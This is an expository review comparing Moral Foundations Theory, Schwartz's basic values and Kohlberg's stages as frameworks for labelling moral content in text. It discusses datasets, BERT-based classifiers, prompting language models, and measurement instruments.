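Dictionaries ignore most of the context, so researchers began collecting human-labelled texts and training classifiers on them. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (2020) covers Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 American election, Hurricane Sandy, the MeToo movement and a set of hateful tweets. Annotators chose from eleven labels, a virtue and a vice for each foundation plus "non-moral". The Reddit collection (2022) draws on twelve forums about American politics, French politics and everyday moral life. Its labels split fairness into equality and proportionality, as the revised questionnaire does. A third large collection consists of the passages that Hopp's online workers read.

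The size of each collection depends on whose paper one reads. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, give one set of figures, and Chen and colleagues and Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, give others:

| Collection | Zangari and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Skorski and Landowska |
|---|---|---|---|
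| Tweets | 35,108 | 34,987 | 33,686 |
| Reddit comments | 16,123 | 17,886 | 17,885 |
| News passages | 35,985 | 34,262 | 54,867 |

The differences are small for tweets and Reddit comments but large for news, where two teams could both report results on "the eMFD data" while using quite different sets of passages.

Dozens of smaller collections followed, some of which extended earlier ones. Johnson and Goldwasser labelled 2,050 tweets by American politicians on six topics, including guns and immigration, and Roy and Goldwasser later used a word list to expand the set to 161,295. Milad Alshomary and colleagues labelled 230,000 argumentative texts automatically, using a lexicon that connects the foundations to Wikipedia concepts. At that scale, automatic labelling is cheaper than human annotation, but a classifier trained on the labels will also learn the lexicon's mistakes.

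Most of the classifiers start from BERT or a similar model, which has learned general patterns of language from a large amount of text. BERT processes each word together with the words on both sides of it, so it can distinguish "fairly common" from "treated fairly". Researchers then fine-tune the model on labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers so that its outputs more closely match the labels.

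Mformer consists of five models trained on the Twitter, Reddit and news collections. Each model gives a yes-or-no answer for one foundation. MoralBERT is a version of BERT fine-tuned for social media discussions. Both use the loose rule that a label counts if even one annotator chose it.

A fine-tuned classifier learns both the theory and the habits of the people who annotated its training data. It also tends to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text, which is a serious limitation for researchers who want to study parliamentary speeches but have only tweets to train on.

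### Asking a language model

With a large language model, researchers can describe the task in words instead of training a classifier. Chen and colleagues compared sending five requests per text, one for each foundation, as earlier researchers had done, with asking for all five labels in a single request. For the 16,123 Reddit comments in the original collection, the first method takes 80,615 requests and the second takes 16,123.

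Asking for all the labels at once was cheaper and more accurate. On the Reddit collection, it raised F1 by 0.03 to 0.25, depending on the foundation and the model. F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.43 for authority and from 0.14 to 0.38 for purity. These are large gains, though 0.38 is still a poor score.

Chen and colleagues think the model does better because it can use the connections between labels. They tested this with a method called a classifier chain, in which each prediction takes the earlier ones into account:

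ŷₖ = hₖ(x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ₋₁)

Here x is the text, ŷₖ is the predicted answer for label k, and hₖ is the classifier for that label. In their version, they asked about one foundation at a time but gave the model the predicted answers for the other four. This raised F1 by 0.09 to 0.29 compared with asking separate questions without those answers, about the same gain as asking about all five at once.

The test supports their explanation, but it doesn't show how the other labels help the model. The model may learn that purity and loyalty often occur together, or it may be less likely to label a text about disobedience "purity" when "authority" is also on the list.

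Adding definitions of the foundations, labelled examples, words from the dictionaries or a request for reasons did not significantly improve results further. The training data probably included enough about MFT for the model to apply the foundations from their names alone. That would give MFT a small advantage over less famous theories, because researchers would not need to explain its terms.

Mformer, a fine-tuned model, scored higher than the prompted model on the kinds of text it had trained on. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), Skorski and Landowska also found that fine-tuned models did better than prompted ones on Twitter and Reddit data. Chen and colleagues compared Mformer with the prompted model on new kinds of text (short moral rules, psychologists' vignettes and debate arguments). The prompted model did better on everything except the arguments, where Mformer was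 slightly ahead for loyalty and purity.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on up to 30,000 examples. Even when the fine-tuned model had all 30,000, the version without fine-tuning was the best of the methods they compared in 12 of 20 combinations of text type and foundation. So a team with good labels for a single platform may still want to train a classifier, while one that works across kinds of text would probably do better with a prompt. The study relied mainly on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have overtaken, so its scores are more useful for deciding how to write prompts than for judging how well AI can label texts today.

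### Why researchers choose MFT

Some researchers defend MFT on its merits. Zangari and colleagues consider it well suited to multicultural applications because its foundations matter in many societies, and they value how it breaks morality into parts. Their evidence comes from questionnaires. In a Swedish study they cite, five factors described people's answers better than two or three did, although the fit was not optimal. Later research in more countries has been less favourable, as Atari and colleagues acknowledge. Even a perfect questionnaire result would not show that an annotator can recognise the foundations in a tweet.

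Skorski and Landowska give a more practical defence. They accept that other ethical theories may capture things that MFT misses, but think it remains best for large-scale text analysis because of its "established usage, data availability, and continued popularity". These reasons are sensible for a team with limited time, but they would support whichever theory had become popular first, whether or not its categories suited the question. Chen and colleagues make a similar point as a criticism. They believe that some frameworks are used more partly because they have more labelled data and other resources.

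The pattern of reuse fits this explanation. Vida and colleagues found the original dictionary in 35 of the 92 papers they surveyed. If all 35 were among the 49 that build on MFT, 71% of the MFT papers used a list designed for sermons. They also found that some of the 25 datasets in their survey derive from others, and they name three later resources that extend the original dictionary.

The choice of labels is further evidence. Of the 84 MFT papers that Reinig and colleagues reviewed, 39 use ten labels and 32 use five, the same sets found in existing word lists and corpora. Reinig and colleagues think this is probably because researchers reuse those resources. Only nine papers add liberty to a standard set, and three others define their own foundations. The theory's founders expected their list to change, but text researchers have mostly not changed it, perhaps because adding a foundation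 requires new data.

The timing of text resources also helps explain MFT's lead. By 2009, MFT had a public tool for analysing text. Age and fame can't explain the lead, since Schwartz's and Kohlberg's theories are both older. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues includes eight collections for MFT and three labelled with Schwartz's values. Those three date from 2022 or later, too late to have much effect on surveys that end in 2023.

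MFT may also have become the default because it has few labels and they correspond well to words. This helps to explain its lead over Kohlberg. "Betray" and "cruel" suggest particular foundations, but no list of words could separate someone who obeys the law out of fear from someone who obeys it on principle. It explains the lead over Schwartz less well, since "success" and "tradition" are just as easy to put on a list. And when researchers split the foundations into virtues and vices, as the largest group does, they have ten labels, the same number as Schwartz's basic values.

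MFT also came with Haidt and Graham's prediction about liberals and conservatives. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* introduced the dictionary as part of a test of that prediction, which gave anyone with a collection of partisan texts a ready research question. The survey by Reinig and colleagues includes 65 papers that apply these tools to a research question. Of these, 46 come from the political and social sciences, but only ten of the 65 state hypotheses and test them for statistical significance. The political prediction seems to have attracted researchers to the theory more than it led them to test it.

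A less cynical explanation is that researchers choose MFT because they are studying moral judgment and MFT is a theory of moral judgment. The review by Ye and colleagues gives this some support. Researchers who study values mostly use Schwartz's theory instead of MFT, which suggests that they pay some attention to fit, at least when they choose between broad subjects. Within the study of morality, though, MFT seems to be the default mainly because its early word lists and data made it the easiest framework to use.

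Language models are now removing much of the extra work of using a framework other than MFT. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) labels the morals of stories with Schwartz's ten values by prompting a language model, without training a classifier. Checking the labels still requires some human judgments, but far fewer than training would. New MFT tools also continue to appear, such as the detector in *Less Is Moral* (2026). If MFT keeps its lead even when switching is easy, habit or suitability will explain that lead better than a shortage of data for other frameworks.

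### What a shared default is worth

The best argument for a default is that it lets researchers compare results. If one team finds appeals to purity in arguments against vaccines and another finds them in arguments against abortion, researchers can use the shared label to ask whether the two movements have something in common. Shared labels also let researchers test a classifier on data it has never seen, or combine collections, as Skorski and Landowska did with more than 250,000 annotations from Twitter, Reddit and the news. Reinig and colleagues add that a theory gives researchers predictions to test and helps them write clearer instructions for annotators. They are more worried about papers that use no theory than about those that use MFT.

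But studies that share a theory can still use different instruments, so their results may not be comparable. To make them comparable, researchers would also have to agree on a label set, a version of the data and a rule for combining annotators' answers.

When a framework is the default, researchers can end up using its categories because they are available, whether or not they fit the question. In the abortion debate, for example, Roy and colleagues found that American liberals and conservatives both appeal to care, but conservatives are concerned about the unborn child and liberals about the woman. A tool that only detects "care" would make the two sides look alike on the point that divides them. Roy and colleagues solved this by also recording whom the writer of each message wanted to protect. Only nine of the 116 papers that Reinig and colleagues reviewed record roles of this kind.

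Languages other than English raise a similar problem. Reinig and colleagues found five papers that used dictionaries for them, typically translations of the English lists that nobody had properly checked. Cheng and Zhang were more thorough with Chinese, adding over 1,200 words to a translation of version 2.0, proposing six further foundations, including diligence and modesty, and testing the result on more than 2,200 short texts. A plain translation would have been much quicker, but it could not have shown whether Chinese writers have moral concerns that the English list omits.

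The same problem arises in English, in debates about compulsory vaccination. Many opponents object that the state has no right to force them. With the usual five labels, an annotator has to file this objection under authority or fairness, or call it non-moral, and each choice loses the point about freedom. Adding a liberty label no longer takes much work. Chen and colleagues included one in their prompt, and GPT-4o-mini made only one mistake in identifying liberty on a set of psychologists' vignettes (an F1 of 0.97). The vignettes are short and deliberately clear, so real arguments about vaccines would be harder, but a team studying them could try the extra label on a few hundred posts before settling for five.

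## Schwartz's values: a wider set of labels arranged in a circle

Some people oppose compulsory vaccination because they think the state has no right to force them, an objection that is hard to label with the five foundations. Schwartz's theory of basic values has a label that fits, self-direction, which covers independent thought and action. Schwartz also claims that his values form a circle, with compatible goals side by side and conflicting goals opposite each other. Haidt and Joseph never made this claim about their foundations.

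### The ten values

Schwartz derives each value from one or more of three things that every society has to deal with: people's biological needs, the demands of coordinating with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. For example, he expects every society to recognise conformity as a value, because people could not work together for long if everyone acted on impulses that hurt others. He distinguishes values from attitudes, which usually concern something specific. Opposing a new motorway is an attitude, and protecting nature is one of the values that might lie behind it.

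| Value | Goal | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
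| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of actions that might upset others or break social rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

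The rows follow the order of the circle, so universalism at the bottom is also next to self-direction at the top.

Neighbouring values can be hard to tell apart. Schwartz separates conformity from tradition by what people submit to. Conformity is submission to people they deal with regularly, such as a parent or a boss, whose expectations may change, while tradition is submission to customs and ideas handed down from the past. He separates benevolence from universalism by who benefits. Looking after a sick brother is an act of benevolence, while giving money to earthquake victims abroad is an act of universalism. An annotator using MFT would probably label both acts as care.

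To check whether the list was complete, researchers in 18 countries added values they thought it lacked. They decided in advance which of the ten values each addition belonged to. The additions correlated with those values as expected, and no eleventh value emerged. Schwartz accepts that no test can prove the list complete, but this is more evidence than MFT's founders had when they chose their original five foundations.

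### Two axes, and nineteen values

Schwartz bases the circle on what happens when people act on their values. Someone who seeks novelty is likely to break with old customs, so stimulation conflicts with tradition. Success tends to bring authority over others, so achievement and power support each other. He summarizes the conflicts in two axes, openness to change versus conservation and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. People can rank the ten values very differently and still experience the same conflicts between them. Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from 67 countries.

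The borders between the values are less important than their order. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues compare the circle to the colour spectrum, where each colour shades into the next. In 1992, Schwartz had already called his division into ten values arbitrary and expected a better one to replace it. The 2012 version has 19 values. It divides self-direction, security, conformity and benevolence in two and universalism in three, splits power into dominance over people and control of resources, and adds humility and "face", the protection of one's public image. Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition were not divided. In a test on 6,059 people from ten countries, the researchers could tell all 19 values apart, and the values came out largely in the predicted order.

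In a study of attitudes to immigration in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about the stability of society were much more likely to think that immigration had bad consequences. Concern for personal safety did not predict this belief at all. A researcher using a single "security" label for both concerns could easily have concluded that opponents of immigration feared for their own safety.

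### The cosine prediction

The circle also leads to a precise prediction about anything else that researchers measure, such as a political opinion. If an opinion correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle and be lowest on the opposite side. Zacharopoulos, Hanel and colleagues, in *Nonlinear Associations between Human Values and Neuroanatomy*, describe the expected pattern as a sine wave, which has the same shape as a cosine:

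r(θ) = m + A cos(θ − θ₀)

Here θ is a value's angle on the circle and r(θ) is its correlation with the opinion. The peak is at angle θ₀, A is the height of the wave, and m is the average of the correlations.

The cosine comes from the two axes. Weide-Pannen (2026), in *Circumplex Analysis*, explains that circular models place each variable on two perpendicular axes. A value at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ. If the opinion is related to the first axis with strength a and to the second with strength b, its correlation with that value is a cos θ + b sin θ. This sum is a single cosine wave with height √(a² + b²).

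Suppose that support for admitting refugees correlates most strongly with universalism, at 0.30. If the ten values are evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart, and the average correlation is zero, the formula gives the other nine:

| Values | Angle from universalism | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0° | 0.30 |
| Benevolence, self-direction | 36° | 0.24 |
| Tradition, stimulation | 72° | 0.09 |
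| Conformity, hedonism | 108° | −0.09 |
| Security, achievement | 144° | −0.24 |
| Power | 180° | −0.30 |

Three numbers (m, A and θ₀) determine all ten correlations, so the data could contradict the theory in many ways. A correlation of 0.20 with achievement, for example, would not fit. Schwartz recommends treating such exceptions as clues that something unusual is affecting the opinion.

An early example used answers from more than 35,000 people in the European Social Survey. As Schwartz expected, those who valued tradition and conformity tended to disagree that gay people should be free to live as they wish. People who valued hedonism or universalism tended to agree, presumably for different reasons, since hedonism is about pleasure and universalism includes tolerance.

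*Detecting Sinusoidal Patterns from Circumplex Models of Psychological Constructs* (Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues, 2018) introduces an index of how closely a set of correlations follows the wave. The fit was adequate to very good for two-thirds of the variables in the European Social Survey. That is a good result for such a simple formula, though it leaves a third of the variables unexplained. The results also suggested some changes to the order of the values.

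A pattern across thousands of people might not reflect conflicts that any one of them experiences. *Does the value circle exist within persons or only across persons* tests this by mapping each person's ratings in five samples that included British adults and Iranian students. The circle appeared in every sample, and the map represented most individuals well.

### The questionnaires and why scores are centred

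In *A Repository of Schwartz Value Instruments*, Schwartz presents four questionnaires. The oldest, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists more than 50 abstract goals, such as equality and pleasure. Respondents rate how important each one is as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance).

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is more concrete. It describes people in a sentence or two each, and respondents say how much each person is like them. One portrait describes someone who likes to be curious and tries to understand all sorts of things. The full version has 40 portraits, and the European Social Survey uses 21.

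Chen and colleagues had a language model check which values each portrait touches on. It found more than one value in 17 of the 40, compared with four of the 30 questions in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The portrait of the curious person, which is meant to measure self-direction, also touched on stimulation. Chen and colleagues treat such overlaps as flaws and suggest new wordings. But the theory predicts some overlap between self-direction and stimulation, because they are neighbours on the circle. A portrait that mixed distant values, such as self-direction and security, would be more worrying.

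Before analysing the answers, researchers usually centre them by subtracting each person's average across all the questions from each of their ratings, because some people give high ratings to everything. Suppose Ana's average rating on the Value Survey is 6 and she gives achievement a 6, while Ben's average is 3 and he gives achievement a 5. Ana's rating is higher, but her centred score is 0 and Ben's is +2. Achievement is therefore a higher priority for Ben, and Schwartz's theory is about priorities.

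Centring makes each person's scores add up to about zero, so if some values correlate positively with an opinion, others must correlate negatively. In the cosine test, negative correlations therefore support the circle only if they belong to values opposite the positively correlated ones.

These scores are less certain to match what people say about their values in their own words. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues asked 767 people to complete the Value Survey and to write for at least six minutes about the values that guide their lives. They identified 16 themes in the essays from words that tended to occur together. People who used more religious words tended to score higher on tradition and lower on self-direction, as expected from the circle. But for most pairs of a theme and a value, one explained less than 1% of the variation in the other.

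One participant had centred scores of 0.88 for self-direction, 0.61 for hedonism and −1.72 for power. In their essay, they wrote about keeping a moral standing with everyone, working hard, earning money honestly and staying positive. Honesty is central to the essay, but it could not have been predicted from the scores. Boyd and colleagues conclude that questionnaires give an inadequate picture of people's values. The essays are also an imperfect standard, since counting religious words in a short text only roughly measures how much religion matters to its writer. Still, the weak match is a reason not to assume that a person's value profile can be inferred from what they write.

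### A test on Reddit arguments

Van der Meer, Jonker and colleagues (2023) made that assumption in *Do Differences in Values Influence Disagreements in Online Discussions?*, where they studied whether people disagree more when their values differ. They considered using MFT but chose Schwartz's theory because it "has more values and a structure among the values", which they thought made it better for comparing individuals. They point out that MFT does not specify how its foundations are related.

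The study used pairs of Reddit comments on five topics, including Brexit, climate change and Black Lives Matter, which annotators had already labelled as agreeing, neutral or disagreeing. It also used 11.4 million other comments by about 19,000 of the same users. A BERT model trained on two collections labelled with Schwartz's values identified which of the ten values each comment mentioned. A user's profile was the share of their mentions that went to each value. If Schwartz's values explain disagreement, users who disagree should have less similar profiles than users who agree.

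Van der Meer and colleagues ran 100 tests, one for each combination of the five topics, four measures of similarity and five minimum numbers of value mentions per user. For each test they calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the data. A factor above 3 favoured a link between values and disagreement, one below 1/3 favoured no link, and anything in between was undecided. Most tests favoured no link. Only six favoured a link, five of them on Black Lives Matter, where users' profiles varied most.

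They also asked 26 people to complete the 21-item PVQ and to say whether they agreed with 22 Reddit comments. Most of these tests were inconclusive. Adding value profiles to a program that predicts whether a reply will agree with the comment above it improved its predictions only slightly.

These results are weak evidence against the idea that clashing values lead to disagreement, because of how the researchers built the profiles. One of their training collections has separate labels for texts that support a value and texts that oppose it, but the researchers merged these into one label for any text that concerns the value. A user who often attacks tradition could therefore have the same profile as one who defends it just as often.

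Using the circle, which was part of their reason for choosing Schwartz, made no clear difference. In the setting with the strongest evidence, their similarity measure that took the values' positions on the circle into account gave a Bayes factor of 12.5, while the same kind of measure without the circle gave 17.5.

### Collections labelled with values

Researchers who want to train or test a tool with Schwartz's values have three main collections. Johannes Kiesel and colleagues published the first set of arguments in 2022, with material from the United States, China, India and Africa. Each argument has a conclusion, a stance and a premise, and annotators marked the values behind it using a list of 20 based on the refined theory. Kiesel and colleagues then organised ValueEval, a shared task in which teams compete on the same data, at SemEval-2023. The 2024 edition used single sentences from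 longer texts instead of whole arguments, with the 19 refined values as labels. ValueNet consists of short descriptions of everyday situations, labelled with the original ten values.

| Collection | Size | Values | What a label records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments (2022) | 5,270 arguments | 20 | The argument draws on the value |
| ValueNet | 21,374 situations | 10 | The situation supports, opposes or is unrelated to the value |
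| ValueEval 2024 | 74,231 sentences | 19 | The sentence expresses the value as attained or constrained |

The last column matters because two tools that both detect "security" can differ in what else they detect. In a sentence about a city that has become dangerous, security is constrained, but a tool trained only to detect the topic would give that sentence the same label as one about a city that has become safe.

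Scores on these collections are modest. When Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini with the names of the values, it reached an average F1 of 0.44 on the American arguments, ahead of a version of BERT that Kiesel and colleagues had trained on that collection. On ValueNet, DeepSeek-V3 chose correctly between support, opposition and no relation 64% of the time. Van der Meer and colleagues report a higher F1 of 0.81 on the arguments, but they made all ten values equally common in their test set, which removes most of the difficulty of finding rare labels. Their figures are more useful for showing how poorly models transfer from one collection to another. A model they trained only on the arguments scored 0.76 on new arguments but 0.46 on ValueNet.

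Some of the errors may be the annotators' own. For example, they applied the label "tradition" to an argument that homeschooling deprives children of life skills and contact with their peers. The language model didn't apply that label, and Chen and colleagues find its answer plausible.

Judging how strongly a text supports a value is harder still. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) had several language models rate texts from −10 to 10 for each value. The models disagreed about whether a text was for or against the value in 48% of cases, and in 29% when they ranked texts against one another instead.

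### Values that are not moral concerns

One ValueNet sentence that Kim and colleagues reproduce is about a boy called Myles, who wanted to impress his parents in his baseball game. It is labeled "achievement", which is correct under Schwartz's definition. But the sentence does not describe or imply anyone doing something right or wrong, so an annotator using MFT would probably mark it "non-moral".

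The main objection to using Schwartz's values as moral labels is that people can want hedonism, achievement and power without making any moral judgment. A researcher who counts every value label as moral language will classify holiday advertisements and job interview advice as moral. The objection is to how researchers use the theory, since Schwartz set out to describe human motivation in general. In *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values*, Alverson warns students that not all values are moral.

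Values are more than likes and dislikes. Schwartz describes them as standards people use to judge actions and policies, and Zacharopoulos and colleagues note that researchers have long thought of them as ideals with an "ought" character. But a person can apply a standard to herself alone. Someone who feels she ought to be more ambitious may not think any worse of a friend who is happy with an easy job. MFT's founders, by contrast, require that people condemn others for violating a foundation. *What Kinds of Value Motives* makes a related distinction between personal and prescriptive values in explaining moral attitudes, because what people want for themselves can differ from what they think everyone should value.

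Dropping the three self-interested labels would not solve the problem. "I love cooking for my grandchildren" expresses benevolence without making a moral claim, even though benevolence is close to what MFT calls care. Victoria University of Wellington's *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?* confirms in a meta-analysis that the two lists are related. Researchers would also lose the labels for what moral concerns compete with. In a dispute over factory owners cutting safety spending to raise profits, power conflicts with universalism, and a list without power would cover only one side.

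It is better to ask annotators both which values the text expresses and whether it judges anything to be right or wrong. The sentence about Myles would get "achievement" and "no". A complaint that athletes who take drugs cheat honest competitors could get "achievement" and "yes". This takes more work, but it lets researchers study moral claims without treating every goal as a moral claim.

### Whether the groups help a classifier

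Schwartz's theory might also make labelling easier. A program that can't reliably recognise 19 values in a sentence could first look for a broader group, then choose among the values in that group. Víctor Yeste and Paolo Rosso tested this in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (February 2026), using an English machine translation of the 2024 ValueEval sentences.

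Yeste and Rosso used eight overlapping groups of values, arranged in four opposing pairs. Two of the pairs are the axes of the circle. The other two contrast personal with social focus, and growth with self-protection. They trained DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on 44,758 sentences and tested it on 14,569 others. The direct version predicted the 19 values in one step, while the gated version could predict a value only if it had first detected the value's group.

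A gate can remove false alarms, but it can't recover sentences that the direct version misses. Suppose that 100 sentences express self-direction and the direct version finds 60 of them. If the program detects the group in 80% of those 60, only 48 get through the gate. Recall drops from 0.60 to 0.48, so precision has to rise considerably to make up for it.

It did not rise enough. The table gives the average F1 for the values in each group, using the best gated version that Yeste and Rosso found:

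| Group | Direct | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | 0.286 | 0.271 |
| Self-protection | 0.321 | 0.306 |
| Social focus | 0.330 | 0.326 |
| Personal focus | 0.305 | 0.287 |
| Openness to change | 0.240 | 0.235 |
| Conservation | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| Self-transcendence | 0.302 | 0.307 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.338 | 0.320 |

The gated version was worse for seven of the eight groups. The differences are small, and Yeste and Rosso trained each version only once, so they warn against reading much into gaps of one or two points. Their statistical tests favoured the direct version for growth, self-protection and personal focus, though. The safest conclusion is that the gate doesn't help.

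An earlier gate, which filtered out sentences that didn't seem to express any value, did no better. The best English system in the 2024 competition had made its decisions in stages like this. On the full set of new sentences, the F1 for telling growth from self-protection was 0.58 with or without the gate. It rose to 0.77 on the sentences that passed the gate, because the gate had removed many that were easy to recognise as having no value, which made the labels less rare among the rest.

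Some simpler changes worked better. Combining several models raised the score for the growth values from 0.286 to 0.303. Yeste and Rosso also recommend adjusting the confidence level required to assign a label. In their summary, they credit this with raising the F1 for social and personal focus from 0.41 to 0.57, but their detailed results show that adjustment alone raised it only to 0.43. The rest of the gain required additional information, such as word lists. They also tried small language models, which did worse than DeBERTa, but did not test large ones.

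Yeste and Rosso suggest that the groups might still help as hints that the program can override. The circle may also have a more basic limitation when applied to single sentences. It describes which goals people find hard to pursue together, and people often mention two goals in the same sentence because they conflict. "We have given up too much freedom for the sake of safety" expresses both self-direction and security, which are on opposite sides of the circle. A fairer test would follow one writer across many sentences and record which value the writer favors each time.

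## Kohlberg's stages: classifying the reasons instead of the concerns

Kohlberg's stages are harder to apply to short texts than foundations or values, because a stage describes a reason and many texts don't give one. The tweet that told parents to teach their children to obey the law is easy to label "authority". Its writer might want children to obey the law because those who break it get punished, or because a society falls apart when people ignore its laws. Kohlberg would place these two reasons at different stages, and we can't tell from the tweet which one the writer had in mind.

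### The Heinz dilemma

For his first study, in the 1950s, Kohlberg interviewed 72 boys from Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16, about a series of moral dilemmas. In the best known, a man called Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer. A druggist has discovered a drug that might save her, but he charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Heinz can borrow only half the money, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

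People can answer yes or no at any stage:

| Stage | Why Heinz should steal the drug | Why he should not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obedience and punishment | He asked first and it isn't a big theft, so he won't get punished | It's against the law and he'll get punished |
| 2. Self-interest and exchange | He may need his wife to look after the children | He might get more years in prison than he could stand |
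| 3. Good relationships | No husband should sit back and watch his wife die | He has tried everything lawful, so nobody can blame him |
| 4. Social order | He has a duty to his wife, but he must repay the druggist and accept his punishment | If everyone with a good reason broke the law, society couldn't function |
| 5. Social contract and rights | Her right to live comes before property | The druggist has a right to fair payment, even when someone is ill |
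| 6. Universal principles | Anyone who didn't know whether he would be the druggist or the wife would put life first | Other patients may need the drug just as badly, and their lives count equally |

At the preconventional level (stages 1 and 2), people think about what will happen to the individual. At the conventional level (stages 3 and 4), they think as members of a family or a society. At the postconventional level (stages 5 and 6), they ask what rules a good society would have.

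Single words don't show a person's stage any more than the choice does. A child at Stage 1 and an adult at Stage 4 may both say that stealing is against the law. If the interviewer asks why that matters, the child can add only that thieves go to jail, whereas the adult can explain what laws do for society. People at Stages 4 and 5 may both mention a right to life. At Stage 4, as Crain explains, they base that right on an authority such as the Bible, and would presumably put property first if their religion did. At Stage 5, they try to work out for themselves what any society ought to protect.

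### A fixed order

Kohlberg followed the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget in thinking that children develop new ways of reasoning when the old ones run into difficulties. Someone at Stage 4 may believe that everyone should obey the law because society depends on it. If a friend points out that Nazi Germany was a well-organised society, that person has a reason to look for a standard for judging laws, and may start moving towards Stage 5.

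Kohlberg claimed that people go through the stages in the same order, without skipping any or going back, though many stop before the end. He thought the order was fixed because each stage is a more adequate way of reasoning than the one before. For example, people at Stage 3 excuse Heinz because his motives were good, while people at Stage 4 still recognize his good motives but also consider what would happen if everyone with good motives stole. Kohlberg made the further claim that the later stages are morally better.

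The evidence for a fixed order is fairly good, although Kohlberg had to change his scoring to get it. In two early studies that followed teenagers over several years, some seemed to skip a stage and others went backwards. Kohlberg decided that his scoring depended too much on what people said and too little on how they reasoned. He and his colleagues developed a new manual from the interviews of seven boys in the original sample. They then used it to score 51 other boys from that sample, interviewed every three or four years over 20 years. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and only about 6% showed signs of going backwards. Changing a test after unwelcome results is risky, but the team at least checked the new manual on boys whose interviews they hadn't used to develop it.

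*Stage structure in objective moral judgments* tested the order differently, by measuring how much importance people gave to reasons from each stage. The scores mostly followed Kohlberg's order, but some people gave Stage 2 reasons more weight than the theory predicts.

With the new manual, Stage 4 became the most common stage only when the boys reached their twenties and thirties, and Stage 5 was never very common. Kohlberg dropped Stage 6 from the manual because he wasn't finding people who consistently reasoned at that stage and couldn't use his dilemmas to distinguish it from Stage 5. Anyone who labels texts with this manual therefore has five stages to choose from.

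People were also less consistent than the word "stage" suggests. Across nine dilemmas, they reasoned at their main stage about two-thirds of the time. Even a correct label for one text may therefore not match the stage at which its writer usually reasons.

### The interview and the Defining Issues Test

Kohlberg's own instrument is the Moral Judgment Interview. The standard form has three dilemmas, each with two competing issues, such as life and law in the Heinz dilemma. The interviewer asks follow-up questions, such as whether Heinz violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him. A trained scorer then compares the person's reasons with the manual's descriptions of each stage. *Mode of Effective Connectivity within a Putative Neural Network Differentiates Moral Cognitions*, a brain-imaging study, used two expert scorers and estimated their reliability at 0.88. Experts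 can evidently apply the manual consistently, but every participant needs an interview, a transcript and hours of skilled work.

James Rest's Defining Issues Test is much quicker. Respondents read a dilemma and a list of questions that someone might consider in resolving it, most of them written to represent a particular stage. For Heinz, one question is whether the community's laws should be upheld, and another is whether it is natural for a loving husband to steal. Respondents choose the four most important questions and rank them. The first gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The P score is the percentage of points that go to postconventional items:

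P = 100 × (points for postconventional items) / (all points)

*Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) counts Stages 5A, 5B and 6 as postconventional, where 5A and 5B are subdivisions of Stage 5.

Each story gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 points, so six stories give 60. Someone who ranks postconventional items second and fourth in one story gets 3 + 1 = 4 points towards her P score. If she gets 21 such points over the six stories, her P score is 100 × 21 / 60 = 35. Her score would be 35 whether the other 39 points went mostly to items about law and order or to items about self-interest.

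Researchers can give the test to large groups because nobody has to read and interpret written answers. *Individual and School Correlates of DIT-2 Scores* (2022) analysed the scores of 16,334 students from 79 American universities and colleges.

The two instruments can give different results for the same person. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) argue that the interview measures only the reasoning people can put into words, which is partly why it finds so little at Stages 5 and 6. On the Defining Issues Test, people can recognise a good argument they couldn't have come up with themselves. They can also pick an item because it sounds impressive, so a high P score doesn't show that someone could make a postconventional argument unaided.

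Text researchers work with material more like the interviewer's, since writers have to produce their own reasons. The quicker test is popular but has not helped them much, because it produces rankings and no text to label.

### What stage labels could add

Suppose one person writes, "Do what the police tell you or you'll end up in jail," and another writes, "Do what the police tell you, because without the law nobody would be safe." An annotator using MFT could reasonably label both comments "authority". Kohlberg's stages would separate them, since the first reason is preconventional and the second belongs to Stage 4. This could matter to a police force that wants cooperation, because the first writer has given no reason to obey when nobody is watching.

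Stage labels can also show what opponents have in common. Crain imagines two children from cultures with different attitudes to fighting. One says that fighting is wrong because you get punished, and the other says it's fine because you don't. Both are at Stage 1. Years later, one might say that society would collapse if everyone fought, and the other that it would collapse if nobody defended their honour. They still disagree, but both have reached Stage 4. A researcher could use stage labels to examine whether the two sides in a public debate differ in their reasoning or only in their conclusions.

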